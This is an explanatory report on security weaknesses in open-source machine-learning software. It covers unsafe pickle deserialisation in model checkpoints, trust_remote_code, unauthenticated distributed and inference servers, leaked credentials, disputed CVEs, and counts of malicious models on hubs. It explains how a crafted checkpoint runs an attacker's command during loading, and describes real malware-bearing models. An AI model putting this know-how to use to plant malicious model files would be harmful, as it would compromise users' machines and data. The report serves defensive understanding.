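# Security gaps in open-source machine-learning software written for research

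## What is research machine-learning software, and what would a security design add to it?

Machine-learning software is code for training models on data and for storing, sharing, testing and running them. Much of it is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change it. Researchers wrote a good deal of it for their own experiments, but hospitals, companies and government laboratories now run the same code for their daily work.

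Research software is code written to run experiments or to accompany a paper, with no promise of secure or supported operation. Operational use means running software as part of real work, where failure or intrusion harms people, data or a mission. The line between a research tool and a finished product is often blurred, and the same package can be well protected in one part and open in another. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries in the field, has a channel for reporting flaws and strict rules about who can publish a release. Yet PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that its features for spreading work over several machines have no authorisation (a check on who may do what) and no encryption, and that the developers left both out for speed.

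This report covers the software around the model. A large, separate literature covers attacks on a model's behaviour, such as slightly altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such images adversarial examples, in a definition that HITRUST, an information security certification organisation, reprints in its glossary. The software may still be working as its developers intended during such an attack. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) instead studies attacks that target "the host system itself rather than the functionality of the model". An intruder who gets into the software can also tamper with the model. For example, the *Security* guide for vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers requests, lists a web address through which a user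 can replace the model's weights (its learned numbers) without a key.

### The layers of a typical stack

A stack is a set of programs that build on one another. The framework is the bottom layer of a machine-learning stack, a general library for building and running models. It does the arithmetic, fits the model to the data, and saves and loads the result. PyTorch and TensorFlow are frameworks for neural networks, and Keras is a simpler interface that works closely with TensorFlow. Scikit-learn and XGBoost are for older and usually smaller kinds of model.

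The best figures on their use come from *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, by the toolmaker JetBrains and the Python Software Foundation, which surveyed more than 30,000 Python users in October and November 2024. Of those users, 38% train models or use them to generate predictions. In that group, 68% use scikit-learn, 66% PyTorch, 49% TensorFlow, 30% Keras and 23% XGBoost; many people use several. (Digregorio and colleagues give slightly lower shares and label them 2024, but their numbers match JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2023 Results*.) The survey counts people rather than installations, and the framework figures do not separate experiments from operational use, but they show that a flaw in any of these five libraries could affect many people.

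Model libraries and hubs sit above the framework. A model library contains ready-made model designs, so users don't have to program them from scratch. Hugging Face Transformers, the most popular library for openly licensed language models, rose from 22% to 28% in the JetBrains survey within a year. A model hub is a site where people share and download models. The Hugging Face Hub, one of the largest, has over 2.1 million models, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Despite its name, PyTorch Hub stores no models itself. A user who loads a model through it downloads a code repository from GitHub and runs the loading code found there.

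Large models need more than one machine, so the next layer is software that divides the work among machines and passes data between them. PyTorch has its own package for this, torch.distributed. Ray is a separate system that many teams use to run jobs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together.

Once a model is ready, an inference server such as vLLM or SGLang runs it and answers requests, usually over a network. In the JetBrains survey, 21% of respondents work on this stage. In-house tools are the most common among them, used by 26%, compared with 24% for Hugging Face and 19% for Amazon SageMaker. Flaws in such private code seldom appear in public catalogues.

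Tracking tools record the settings and results of each training run, and some also keep copies of the models. TensorBoard (24%) and MLflow (22%) are the most common, and 45% of respondents use no tracking tool. Test harnesses give a model a set of questions and score its answers. Half of those who named a training platform work in Jupyter Notebook, a program that combines code, results and notes on one page.

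The upper layers inherit the assumptions of the lower ones. vLLM's developers explain that their server uses torch.distributed even on a single machine, and PyTorch may then open a service that listens on all the machine's network interfaces. An operator who installed vLLM to answer questions from a web page may not know this service exists.

### Basic security vocabulary

A checkpoint is a file that stores a model's weights, sometimes with code or settings. TensorFlow's documentation uses the word only for a file of weights, which requires the user to supply the model's structure separately. A weights-only file gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that it partly shifts the risk to the model's code, which the user still has to get from someone.

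To write a checkpoint, a program serialises the objects in its memory, turning them into a string of bytes. Deserialisation rebuilds objects in memory from a file or a network message. With some formats, including Python's built-in pickle, the rebuilding can run code. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists unsafe deserialisation as *CWE-502* in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry attributes the weakness to a protection missing from the design and describes it as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products. That label has no figure to support it, so it is best read as expert opinion.

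Attackers usually aim for arbitrary code execution, which means running any program they choose on the victim's machine. Doing this over a network is called remote code execution. The attacker's program has the same permissions as the account it runs under, so the damage depends heavily on what that account can access.

A trust boundary is the point where data from someone untrusted enters a system and has to be checked. MITRE compares it to a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Designers choose where to put that line. vLLM's developers put it around the whole Ray cluster, so they trust anyone who can run code anywhere in the cluster as much as they trust the main server process. That choice is defensible if the cluster belongs to one team, but poor if several departments share it.

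A threat model states which attackers and attacks a system is meant to withstand. NIST's glossary describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. In Digregorio and colleagues' threat model, for example, the attacker wants to run code on the victim's machine and can create, alter and distribute model files, either by uploading them to a hub or by sending them directly to the victim. This attacker has no earlier access to the machine and cannot change its settings. A defence that stops this attacker may do nothing against someone already on the same network, because the threat model leaves that person out.

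A publicly disclosed flaw in a specific product normally receives a CVE, a public identifier for that vulnerability. The CVE Program's *About CVE* page explains that partner organisations around the world assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many records also have a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. In the current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is "high" and 9.0 or more is "critical". NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that the score measures severity, not risk, because it does not account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or what the affected machine is used for. A missing score does not mean that a flaw is minor. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add details such as severity scores to every CVE in its database and would concentrate on the most important ones, after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

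Whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends on the threat model, as one PyTorch record shows. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, covers CVE-2024-48063, a case of remote code execution through deserialisation in a PyTorch feature for distributed computing. The score is 9.8 out of 10, but several parties dispute the record because PyTorch is supposed to work this way. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* page, which covers the Linux distribution's own packages, calls it a "non issue" because PyTorch's documentation restricts the feature to internal communication. The two databases also disagree on whether a fix exists. OSV gives version 2.5.0 as the fixed one, while Debian lists 2.6.0 as still vulnerable. The behaviour is a critical flaw if the threat model includes an attacker on the internal network, and otherwise it is not a flaw. Any count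 of vulnerabilities in machine-learning software therefore depends partly on what the developers promised.

### What a security design contains

A security design is the set of decisions developers make about attackers before an attack. It normally begins with a threat model, which PyTorch did not give its users for a long time. In version 1.13.1, PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues* was seven lines long and covered only how to report a flaw. By version 2.6.0, the policy had grown to 87 lines and included advice on untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed computing. This longer policy is a threat model, but it leaves most of the security work to users and states that none of the dangers in its advice count as vulnerabilities of PyTorch.

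A security design would also add authentication, which checks who is making a request. vLLM's operators can set a key that clients must present, but the key protects only some of the server's web addresses, and the developers warn against relying on it alone. This limit is part of the design, but authentication can also fail because of a bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) records a bug, with a score of 9.1, that let clients use vLLM without the key in all versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. Installing a newer version fixes the bug but does not extend the key to the other addresses.

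Input checks confirm that data is what it should be before a program acts on it. For example, a client could send vLLM a compressed array of a few hundred bytes that expanded to hundreds of gigabytes and exhausted the server's memory. The server now checks the declared size before expanding an array, and by default it refuses arrays above two gigabytes.

Least privilege means that each program and person gets only the access their job requires, so an attacker who breaks into one part of a system gains little else. vLLM's default on a Ray cluster of several machines doesn't follow this principle. The main process copies nearly all its environment variables (named settings that often include passwords and access tokens) to the worker machines, unless the operator lists the ones to exclude.

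A safe default is a setting that protects users who change nothing, as most users do. vLLM has both safe and unsafe defaults. Its developers describe traffic between its machines as "insecure by default", but plug-ins that add web addresses to the server stay off until the operator names them.

A security design also covers work outside the running program, such as a promise to users that someone will fix flaws for a stated period. According to PyTorch's documentation, no more security patches are planned for TorchServe, an inference server for PyTorch models. Organisations that still run it have to fix any new flaws themselves or replace it.

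The last element is known provenance, which means knowing who made a file and that nobody has changed it since. PyTorch's developers protect the provenance of their own releases by building each one on a machine that the cloud provider allocates for the purpose, without reusing stored parts from earlier builds. On model-sharing platforms, however, trust relationships are more implicit and less well understood than in traditional software, according to a study of eight platforms by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026).

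Several of these elements appear in PyTorch's policy, but as duties of the user, who should limit permissions, install updates, check inputs and find out where code came from. Whether that is enough depends on the user. Suppose a student runs a training script on a private machine, with public images and a checkpoint from a colleague. Nobody else can reach the machine, the disk holds little worth stealing, and the student can restart the script if it fails. Authentication and input checks would add almost nothing. Now suppose a hospital runs the same script on patient scans, using several machines on its internal network and a checkpoint that a stranger uploaded to a hub. The checkpoint now crosses a trust boundary. Staff computers, scanners and visiting contractors may share the network, and according to PyTorch's policy, anybody with access to the network can run code with the privileges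 of the account running the job. In the hospital, that account can read patient records. A failed run may also delay work that doctors are waiting for. The finished model needs protection too, because others can sometimes recover training data from its weights, so publishing it might reveal details about patients.

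## Why does research software leave security out?

The student in the example above saves time by leaving out authentication and input checks, and loses almost nothing. Writers on the subject add that researchers earn credit for speed and accuracy, do not expect attacks, abandon code once the paper is out, and often work in teams too small to include security staff. Developers of large frameworks also say that such controls slow their software down. These explanations are plausible, but few people have tested them. Most of the evidence comes from scans of published code, which can show what programmers left out but not why.

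### The Kaggle study of 2023

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where entrants usually try to make the most accurate predictions. In 2023 it released a large collection of its users' code. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which works on the security of AI systems, analysed the Python files and notebooks in it. Users had run these roughly 3.5 million files on Kaggle between April 2020 and August 2023. Many were successive versions of the same file, so the number of separate projects was smaller.

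The team relied mainly on two open-source tools. TruffleHog searches for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and the team counted only those the tool confirmed still worked. Semgrep checks code, without running it, against a list of risky patterns. The team applied 162 rules, some for Python in general and others from the security company Trail of Bits that focus more on machine learning.

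TruffleHog found over 140 different live credentials for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud service, GitHub and other companies. That is only roughly one for every 25,000 files, but a single key can be enough to run up a large bill or reach private data. The team reported the credentials to Kaggle on August 24, 2023, and Kaggle took steps to reduce the risk.

The most common risk was unsafe deserialisation. The files imported pickle almost 5,000 times, but imported ONNX, a safer format for models, only nine times. That comparison somewhat exaggerates researchers' preference for pickle, because pickle can store nearly any Python object and ONNX stores only models. The team also found over 45,000 cases in which code loaded pickle files through pandas, joblib or NumPy, three common libraries for handling data. Researchers who used pickle this way may not have thought about the format at all. Current versions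 of NumPy, however, refuse to load pickled objects unless the user changes a setting. The team quotes one notebook whose author had changed it and then loaded every file in a folder that way.

The team found no code that loaded models from a source an attacker could easily hijack, and no web address in the files appeared on Google's list of malicious sites.

The team acknowledges several limits to the study. All the code came from one site, Kaggle, where the organisers usually provide the data and reward quick improvements. The tools could find only what their rules covered, and more rules about deserialisation would produce more findings about it. Probably only some of the findings were exploitable. The team also expected that code on GitHub might look safer, because more of it is finished software. But when it examined over 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories there, it found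 credentials in the code and every other type of problem it had seen on Kaggle. It gives no counts for GitHub, so the two sites can't be compared in detail.

### Newer measurements

Later scans cover other kinds of code, so we can't use them to judge whether habits on Kaggle have improved. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* is the closest in method. Siddiq and colleagues ran Semgrep and two similar tools on model repositories that include their own Python code. They first discarded files that would not run when someone loads the model, which left 67,009 of 128,487 files. On Hugging Face, Semgrep flagged 1,691 of 36,697 repositories (4.6%), and about 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialisation. On the much smaller PyTorch Hub, it flagged 10 of 26 repositories.

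Unsafe deserialisation was still the leading finding in 2026, this time in code that people publish for others to run. But Semgrep found nothing in most of the Hugging Face repositories, and the researchers note that such patterns are not always exploitable. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle was still common among the most popular models on Hugging Face.

Credentials also keep leaking. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined the small web applications that people host on model hubs. On Hugging Face, the source code of 3,209 applications exposed 2,934 different access tokens, even though the site uses TruffleHog to look for them. Other figures in the study imply that there were about 939,000 applications in total, so if the study scanned them all, about one in 300 exposed a token.

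That rate is not obviously worse than the rate for ordinary software. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian detected at least one secret in 4.61% of the 69.6 million public GitHub repositories it scanned for 2024. GitGuardian's count may include secrets that no longer work, and its detectors differ from TruffleHog's, so the two rates do not prove that machine-learning developers are more careful. They do suggest that programmers of all kinds commonly leave keys in code, and that research culture alone does not fully explain the problem.

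### Rewards, and the belief that nobody is attacking

NVIDIA's team suspects that researchers leave security out because they put rapid experimentation first and do not see themselves as targets, since they usually are not running a service for customers. The team inferred this from the code and did not interview the programmers.

Much of the Kaggle data fits the idea that people neglect what earns no credit. The team found no imports of the common libraries for testing a model against deliberately misleading inputs, and just one import of a library for protecting the privacy of training data. Neither kind of library would normally have improved a competitor's score. But a competition is an extreme case, because it reduces success to a single number. The GitHub repositories are a better test because their developers weren't competing on a leaderboard, and the team found the same types of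 problems there.

Researchers' need for speed seems to explain their use of pickle better than it explains leaked keys. Saving an object with pickle takes one short command, while ONNX requires the user to convert the model first. When an experiment may change within the hour, that conversion takes extra time and has no visible benefit.

The belief that attackers have no interest in researchers is wrong. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) describes an attack on people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux between December 25 and 30, 2022. Attackers had replaced one of PyTorch's dependencies with a malicious package that collected sensitive information from the victims' computers and sent it out. Amazon also says attackers' AI agents found and used a flaw in a medical imaging tool in about 11 minutes, according to TrustList's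 *MONAI Label zero-day found by attackers' AI agents has no patched release*.

PyTorch's developers expect attacks. Their security policy describes the specialised hardware on which they test new code as "a lucrative target for resource misuse", so a regular contributor must approve a newcomer's code before it runs there. We can't infer from this how often attackers target individual researchers, and the risk to any one experiment may well be small.

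Kaggle may also have encouraged carelessness by running users' code on temporary machines, separate from their own computers. NVIDIA's team suspects that this made security feel less important. The separation would limit the damage from a malicious pickle file, but not from a leaked key, which can be used from any computer.

### Small teams and code that outlives its paper

Research software often depends on very few people. *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) summarises a 2022 survey of 1,324 people who develop such software, across all fields of research and in 44 countries, most of them at universities. Projects typically had one to three developers. About 53% of the answers gave a "bus factor" of one, meaning that the project would be in serious trouble if one person left. Since 58% of the participants described themselves as professional developers, many of these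 teams can evidently write good code, but a team of two is unlikely to include a security specialist.

Hegewald and Beyer ran OpenSSF Scorecard, an automatic tool that rates a code repository's security practices from 0 to 10, on 3,248 research software projects from many disciplines. Most of the projects had passed peer review at a software journal that expects at least three months of work behind each submission, so the sample is probably better than average. The mean score was 3.5, while the tool's makers recommend at least 7.

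The mean was about 4.8 in an earlier study of two large collections of general open-source packages, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The tool has become stricter since then, which may explain part of that gap.

Some of the individual results fit the small-team explanation. For example, 62.9% of the projects scored zero on code review, which a lone developer cannot do because it requires a second person to check each change.

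Other results fit that explanation less well. 69.6% of projects scored zero on branch protection, the GitHub settings that can stop people from overwriting the main copy of the code or changing it without review. Among the projects whose automated jobs the tool could assess, 96.9% gave those jobs more permissions than they needed. One person can change many of these settings without help. Hegewald and Beyer therefore suggest that developers may lack awareness of security or knowledge of what GitHub offers, as well as time and money. They call these causes speculative and ask for surveys of developers.

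The same scan offers some of the best evidence that research code outlives the work that produced it. It gave 63.5% of the projects a zero for maintenance because they were archived or inactive, yet anyone can still download them. A small tool that does one job may need no further changes, so inactivity is not always neglect. It becomes a problem when somebody discovers a flaw in the tool or in a library it uses. When scanned, 62.8% of the projects had no known unfixed vulnerabilities, but 21.8% had at least ten.

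However, a shortage of staff can't fully explain why security is left out. PyTorch and TensorFlow have had the backing of large companies and run formal programmes for reporting flaws, yet their developers still left basic controls out of some features and explained why in writing.

### PyTorch's policy as a threat model

PyTorch's developers tell users that "Pytorch models are programs", so users should take the same precautions with a stranger's model as with a stranger's program. The developers recommend running such a model in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Their definition of an untrusted model covers models by unknown developers and models that use data from unknown sources. Read literally, the second category would include many language models trained on text from the open web.

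PyTorch's security policy does not count the dangers it lists as vulnerabilities. Under this policy, PyTorch has worked as designed if a user loads an untrusted model without restrictions and the model takes over the computer. The same applies if an intruder runs code through the distributed features, where the developers left out authorisation and encryption "for performance reasons".

This affects anyone who tracks vulnerabilities, because published reports can later be disputed or withdrawn. The CVE Program published the disputed record from the previous section, CVE-2024-48063, on October 29, 2024. The record's change history shows that editors added the dispute note three days later, with a link to the distributed-features part of PyTorch's policy. A similar report on GitLab's *PyTorch* page is marked "withdrawn" because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

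People who have to protect a network may see it differently. In *Critical Vulnerability in PyTorch*, the IT department of the University of California, San Francisco, a medical university, warned its users that remote code execution in the same PyTorch component could let an attacker steal sensitive AI data. That is a sensible warning for a hospital network, whatever PyTorch's developers intended the component for.

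In the policy, the developers also give an assurance that, to their knowledge, PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is meant to load only weights, is secure. In April 2025 a researcher showed that a file could still run code in that mode. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) quotes the researcher's report, which cites that assurance. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records another break of the same mode, with a severity of 8.8. Neither advisory dismisses the problem as intended behaviour.

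New reports keep testing what counts as a security flaw. In early December 2026, Debian listed eight new CVEs for PyTorch functions that load or package models, four of them for unsafe deserialisation, and marked all eight as unfixed in every release it tracks. The list does not indicate whether PyTorch's developers accept them as flaws.

PyTorch's policy has kept the same position on distributed features since the developers first wrote it down. A later revision, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, added 24 lines about protecting the project's own build system but did not change the paragraph on distributed features.

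### Is performance a good reason?

The policy contains no measurements, so readers can't tell how much the missing controls would slow the software. Speed is a stronger reason to leave out encryption than authorisation. Machines that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and encryption adds work to every message. A program could authorise each connection just once, when it opens. This would keep out attackers who simply connect and send a job, though not every attacker on the network.

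PyTorch's developers have chosen security over performance elsewhere. They accept much slower builds for official releases to protect users from tampering. TorchServe, their now unmaintained inference server, requires an access token by default. In both cases, they expected outsiders to be involved. They seem to have favored performance where they assumed that everyone on the network was a colleague, so the decision depends on the threat model at least as much as on speed.

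*A Secure Future for Open-Source Computational Science and Engineering* (2022) lists the effects of security practices on the performance, openness and reproducibility of research software as questions for future research. A program that refuses old file types, for example, might prevent other scientists from repeating a published experiment.

### How TensorFlow compares

In their policy, TensorFlow's developers also call models programs and say that their server for distributed computing has no authorisation or encryption "for performance reasons". The two paragraphs match almost word for word, so one project probably adapted the other's text. The shared explanation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because the two teams may not have weighed security against performance independently.

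The policies differ in how they define a flaw. PyTorch's developers name the topics they exclude. TensorFlow's developers exclude more, because they accept a report only if the problem occurs in a situation they have described as safe. They consider it safe to process untrusted files in eight data formats, including PNG images, WAV audio and CSV tables. The list omits JPEG, the usual format for photographs, and all video formats. They advise users to open all other untrusted files in a sandbox. An organisation that accepts photographs from the public could easily process files outside the safe list without noticing.

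TensorFlow's developers also make users responsible for keeping different customers' models apart on a shared server, and do not count it as a vulnerability if one model crashes the whole server. Their advice is clear, and they are unusually honest about what the software can't do. But following the advice is a lot to ask of a small laboratory, which would have to read the document, recognise that its setup falls outside the safe cases, and build the missing protection.

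### Research-only labels

Some developers label their software as research code to limit what they promise. CrypTen, a library from Meta (formerly Facebook), lets several parties compute on encrypted data without revealing it to one another. Its PyPI page describes it as "currently not production ready" and mainly a research framework.

Even a tool designed to protect sensitive data can leave out an entire class of attacker, which is a normal simplification in research on new methods. When Meta (2019) released the CrypTen library, it explained that CrypTen assumes participants are "honest but curious", meaning that they may try to learn secrets from the data they receive but follow the rules of the protocol. The threat model excludes attackers who break those rules, and Meta said that CrypTen needed more safeguards before production use.

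The intended users probably could not have added the missing security themselves. Lin (2021) wrote for Meta in *ELI5* that "we shouldn't expect ML researchers to also be cryptography experts".

Other projects have since built on CrypTen. OpenMined's *CrypTen Integration into PySyft* describes how developers made it a component of PySyft, another privacy library. CrypTorch, a newer framework from the PAWS lab at Penn State, installs a modified copy of CrypTen. CrypTorch is a university project, so this doesn't prove that anyone uses CrypTen to protect real patients or customers. But people who install a different package that contains CrypTen may miss the warning on CrypTen's own page, because they have no particular reason to visit that page.

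Developers can also label only part of a program as experimental. The llama.cpp project, whose software runs language models on ordinary computers, does not accept vulnerability reports about server features labelled this way, according to its *SECURITY.md*. This is more precise than labelling the whole project, but operators still need to know which features they have switched on.

### When leaving security out is reasonable

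Not all research code needs as much protection as a banking system. Heiland, Thomas and colleagues argued in *Toward a Research Software Security Maturity Model* (2013) that security is a matter of degree, and that the right amount depends on how people will deploy and use the software. They proposed that the research community agree on a set of security levels so that developers could see what each kind of use requires.

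For an isolated experiment like the student's, with trusted files, public data and a private machine, the right level of security can be very low. Writing more controls would take time from the research, and a small team would have to maintain them. Most of this code is never run again, often because the experiment failed, so securing all of it in advance would be a poor use of public money.

The defence fails when the code is used where those conditions no longer hold. This happens most often when someone reuses the code. A developer who copies a loading function may not know that its original author only loaded files from a trusted colleague. Developers of inference servers have copied unsafe code from one another like this. The makers of Ray have also argued with security researchers over who is responsible once a cluster is open to the internet.

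Defaults have a similar effect, because people tend to keep the settings they start with. NVIDIA's team says of its own study that the habits and settings researchers adopt during experiments can last into finished products. TensorFlow's "eager mode" is a small example. It makes programs easier to write and debug, and TensorFlow's developers intend it for use during development. It skips some of the checks that other modes perform on a model's operations. The developers expect this to have little effect on security, since an attacker would already need control of the model, but they still advise against using eager mode to serve models. Yet it has been the default since version 2, so an operator who wants to follow the advice has to know about the setting and change it.

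## Why can loading a model file run an attacker's program?

Many model files are closer to programs than to data. To get the weights out, Python has to carry out instructions stored in the file, and whoever made the file chose those instructions. Other models come with separate Python code that runs on the user's computer during loading. Attackers have used both methods, although malicious models are a tiny share of what people upload.

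### How pickle works

When Python pickles an object, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding that object. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes this list as a simple program that Python runs when someone loads the file. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the usual PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive that contains such a program in a file named data.pkl.

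Python follows the file's instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the top. Many instructions only add a number or a piece of text. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) identifies six that can lead to code execution. Among them, GLOBAL finds a function by its name and puts it on the stack, and REDUCE takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

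An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint contains the name of a PyTorch function that builds an array of weights, along with the inputs for that function, and Python calls the function when it loads the file. A malicious checkpoint names a different function, such as one that passes commands to the operating system, and includes the attacker's command as the input. Plain pickle has no list of permitted functions, so Python makes this call too.

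The attacker's program starts while Python is still rebuilding the model from the file, before the loading function returns, so any check on the finished model comes too late. The file can also produce a normal model, in which case the user sees no error and gets sensible predictions.

Python's developers intended pickle to work this way. Some objects can't be restored by copying their contents, so a class may define its own instructions for rebuilding its objects, and those instructions can call functions.

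### Why researchers use it anyway

The same flexibility makes pickle convenient. A researcher who wants to pause a training run and continue the next day needs the weights, the settings and the state of the training algorithm, and pickle can save all of them with one line of code. XGBoost has its own JSON-based file format, which contains no executable code, but the format leaves out some training settings. Digregorio and colleagues found that XGBoost's developers recommend pickle to users who want to save those settings too.

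Python's manual warns against loading untrusted pickle files, and Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explained the danger for shared models. Robust Intelligence (2022), which sold AI security products, wrote that loading strangers' pickle files had become standard practice despite such warnings.

Pickle files remain common. *PickleBall* found that 21% of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month came only as pickle files, so users couldn't choose a safer file from the same page. These pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

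### Why a virus scan is not enough

Scanning a file for viruses is sensible, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the file is safe. Antivirus programs are best at recognising known malware, and a malicious pickle file may contain only one short command that downloads the malware later. Attackers can also hide the harmful part by compressing or encoding it. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* notes that joblib, a popular tool for saving scikit-learn models, loads compressed files directly. Protect AI sells model scanners and scans the files on Hugging Face.

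Hugging Face therefore runs a second scan, which lists the functions a pickle file imports. The list helps, but the same function can be harmless with one input and dangerous with another. Hugging Face also supports digital signatures, but its *Pickle Scanning* page explains that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe.

Looking at the weights helps even less, because the usual way to see them is to load the file, which runs the attacker's program. Some tools can read the weights without running anything, but the malicious instruction is stored alongside them and doesn't have to change them.

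### A worked case: CVE-2025-23298

Researchers and online shops use NVIDIA's Merlin Transformers4Rec library to build recommender systems, which predict what a customer will want next from what they have just looked at. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes how a team at the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for finding and reporting flaws, examined the way the library loads checkpoints.

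One function in the library restored a saved training run by passing the checkpoint straight to PyTorch's load command, without restricting what the pickle instructions could do. This is safe if the checkpoint comes from the user's own earlier run. But people also download checkpoints or get them from colleagues, and Girnus writes that developers often assume such files are safe. The team tested the function with a malicious checkpoint they had built, and its command ran before the library had loaded any weights.

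Girnus says the flaw could give an attacker root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. The flaw doesn't grant these privileges by itself, but in deployed systems the process that loads the file often has far more access than it needs. Girnus was most worried about automated systems that load new models without anyone looking at them first.

The published severity score of 7.8 assumes that the attacker already has some access to the machine, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-23298* (2025). The same record lists an estimated 0.018% probability of exploitation, and Girnus reports no real attack that used the flaw. A similar flaw in the same library, which NVIDIA disclosed that December, scored 8.8 (Tenable, *CVE-2025-33213*, 2025). That score assumes that the attacker works over a network, has no prior access and needs a user to do something, such as open a file. These assumptions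 are closer to how people share models.

The Zero Day Initiative reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on May 22, 2025, and the advisory came out on August 13. NVIDIA replaced the plain load with one that accepts only the types of object on an allowlist. In *Pickle allowlist in utils/serialization.py is bypassable*, the GitHub user shaun0927 pointed out that the allowlist had two entries for Python's built-in functions, and that the second silently replaced the first. The second entry left out several harmless items and permitted a general-purpose function that attackers can use to reach functions outside the list. The report contains no working attack, but anyone can check the duplicate entry by reading the code. The project later removed the allowlist file.

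In June 2026 the Zero Day Initiative published an advisory on another case of unsafe deserialisation, in the library's main function for loading models. In August 2026 it published an advisory on the same problem in the function that Girnus's team had examined 15 months earlier. NVIDIA issued updates for both flaws.

Hugging Face Transformers, a much more widely used library, had nearly the same flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-1839 Detail* describes an unrestricted load in the library's training code. The dangerous file, which is separate from the weights, stores the state of the random number generator so that a resumed run continues exactly where it stopped. A user who checked the weights file could still have loaded the attacker's code from the small file next to it. The flaw affected people with PyTorch versions older than 2.6, and Transformers 5.0.0rc3 fixed it, according to OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855*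 (2026).

### Models that come with their own code

The second route is through Python files published alongside a model's weights, and it doesn't involve pickle. Early neural networks were built from standard layers, so a settings file could describe them completely. Many newer models have parts that the common libraries don't include, such as an unusual way of tracking word order. Their developers publish the code for those parts so that users don't have to write it themselves.

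If a user sets the trust_remote_code option to true, Hugging Face Transformers downloads the Python files that come with a model and runs them with the user's own permissions. PyTorch Hub has a similar option called trust_repo. A model can come with malicious Python files whatever format its weights are in, including safetensors.

An attacker could copy a popular model, add harmful code and publish it as an improved version. Breaking into a respected developer's account would work better, because users already trust that developer. The Hacker News (2026) reported an attack resembling the first kind in May 2026. Someone had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, and published a fake version under a similar name. The fake included a Python file, loader.py, that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers. Hugging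 Face has since disabled access to the fake model.

To count the models that need custom code, Siddiq and colleagues started with 15 model hubs and kept the five that were public, allowed a full count and let models run their own code. On the three large hubs, they counted a repository if it had the "custom code" label or contained Python files with the names that loading tools look for. On OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted everything.

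| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The researchers report that 2–4% of models on the large hubs come with custom code, around 45,000 repositories in total, though their exact figures add up to about 46,000. The number of different models is probably lower, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other sites in bulk. But the percentages understate how often users meet custom code, since a famous model counts only once. The study's own example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open language models of 2025. On Hugging Face, new repositories with custom code rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022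 to 4,898 in April 2025.

The platforms also differ in what they check. In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five documented to scan uploads automatically. Its "verified" badges confirm which organisation runs an account, but nobody has audited the code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before publishing it, which is practical for 16 repositories but would not be for two million. PyTorch Hub prompts users to confirm that they trust a repository, and ModelScope shows a warning only after the download. None of the five runs custom code in a full sandbox.

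Warnings and prompts work only if people understand them. Siddiq and colleagues also read just over 600 online discussions about these options. Many users thought that trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. Some understood it and refused to use it, and a few competitions and leaderboards ban it.

### How common are malicious models?

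The most careful count comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a detection tool and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The tool searched for risky functions and traced what the code did with them, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. The team found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used a Keras feature that stores Python code inside a model.

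People published the malicious files in the 91 models between March 2022 and June 2024, not all during those three months. Some contained only demonstrations by security researchers, which did no direct harm. The true number could be higher, because no one has a complete list of malicious models against which to test the tool.

One account had uploaded ten models that connected the victim's computer to an outside server and let whoever ran the server control the computer. Their labels described them as research and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked. The study also found nine malicious scripts among 176,386 datasets, including one that stole passwords from Chrome. At the time, Hugging Face's tools ran a dataset's scripts by default when a user loaded it.

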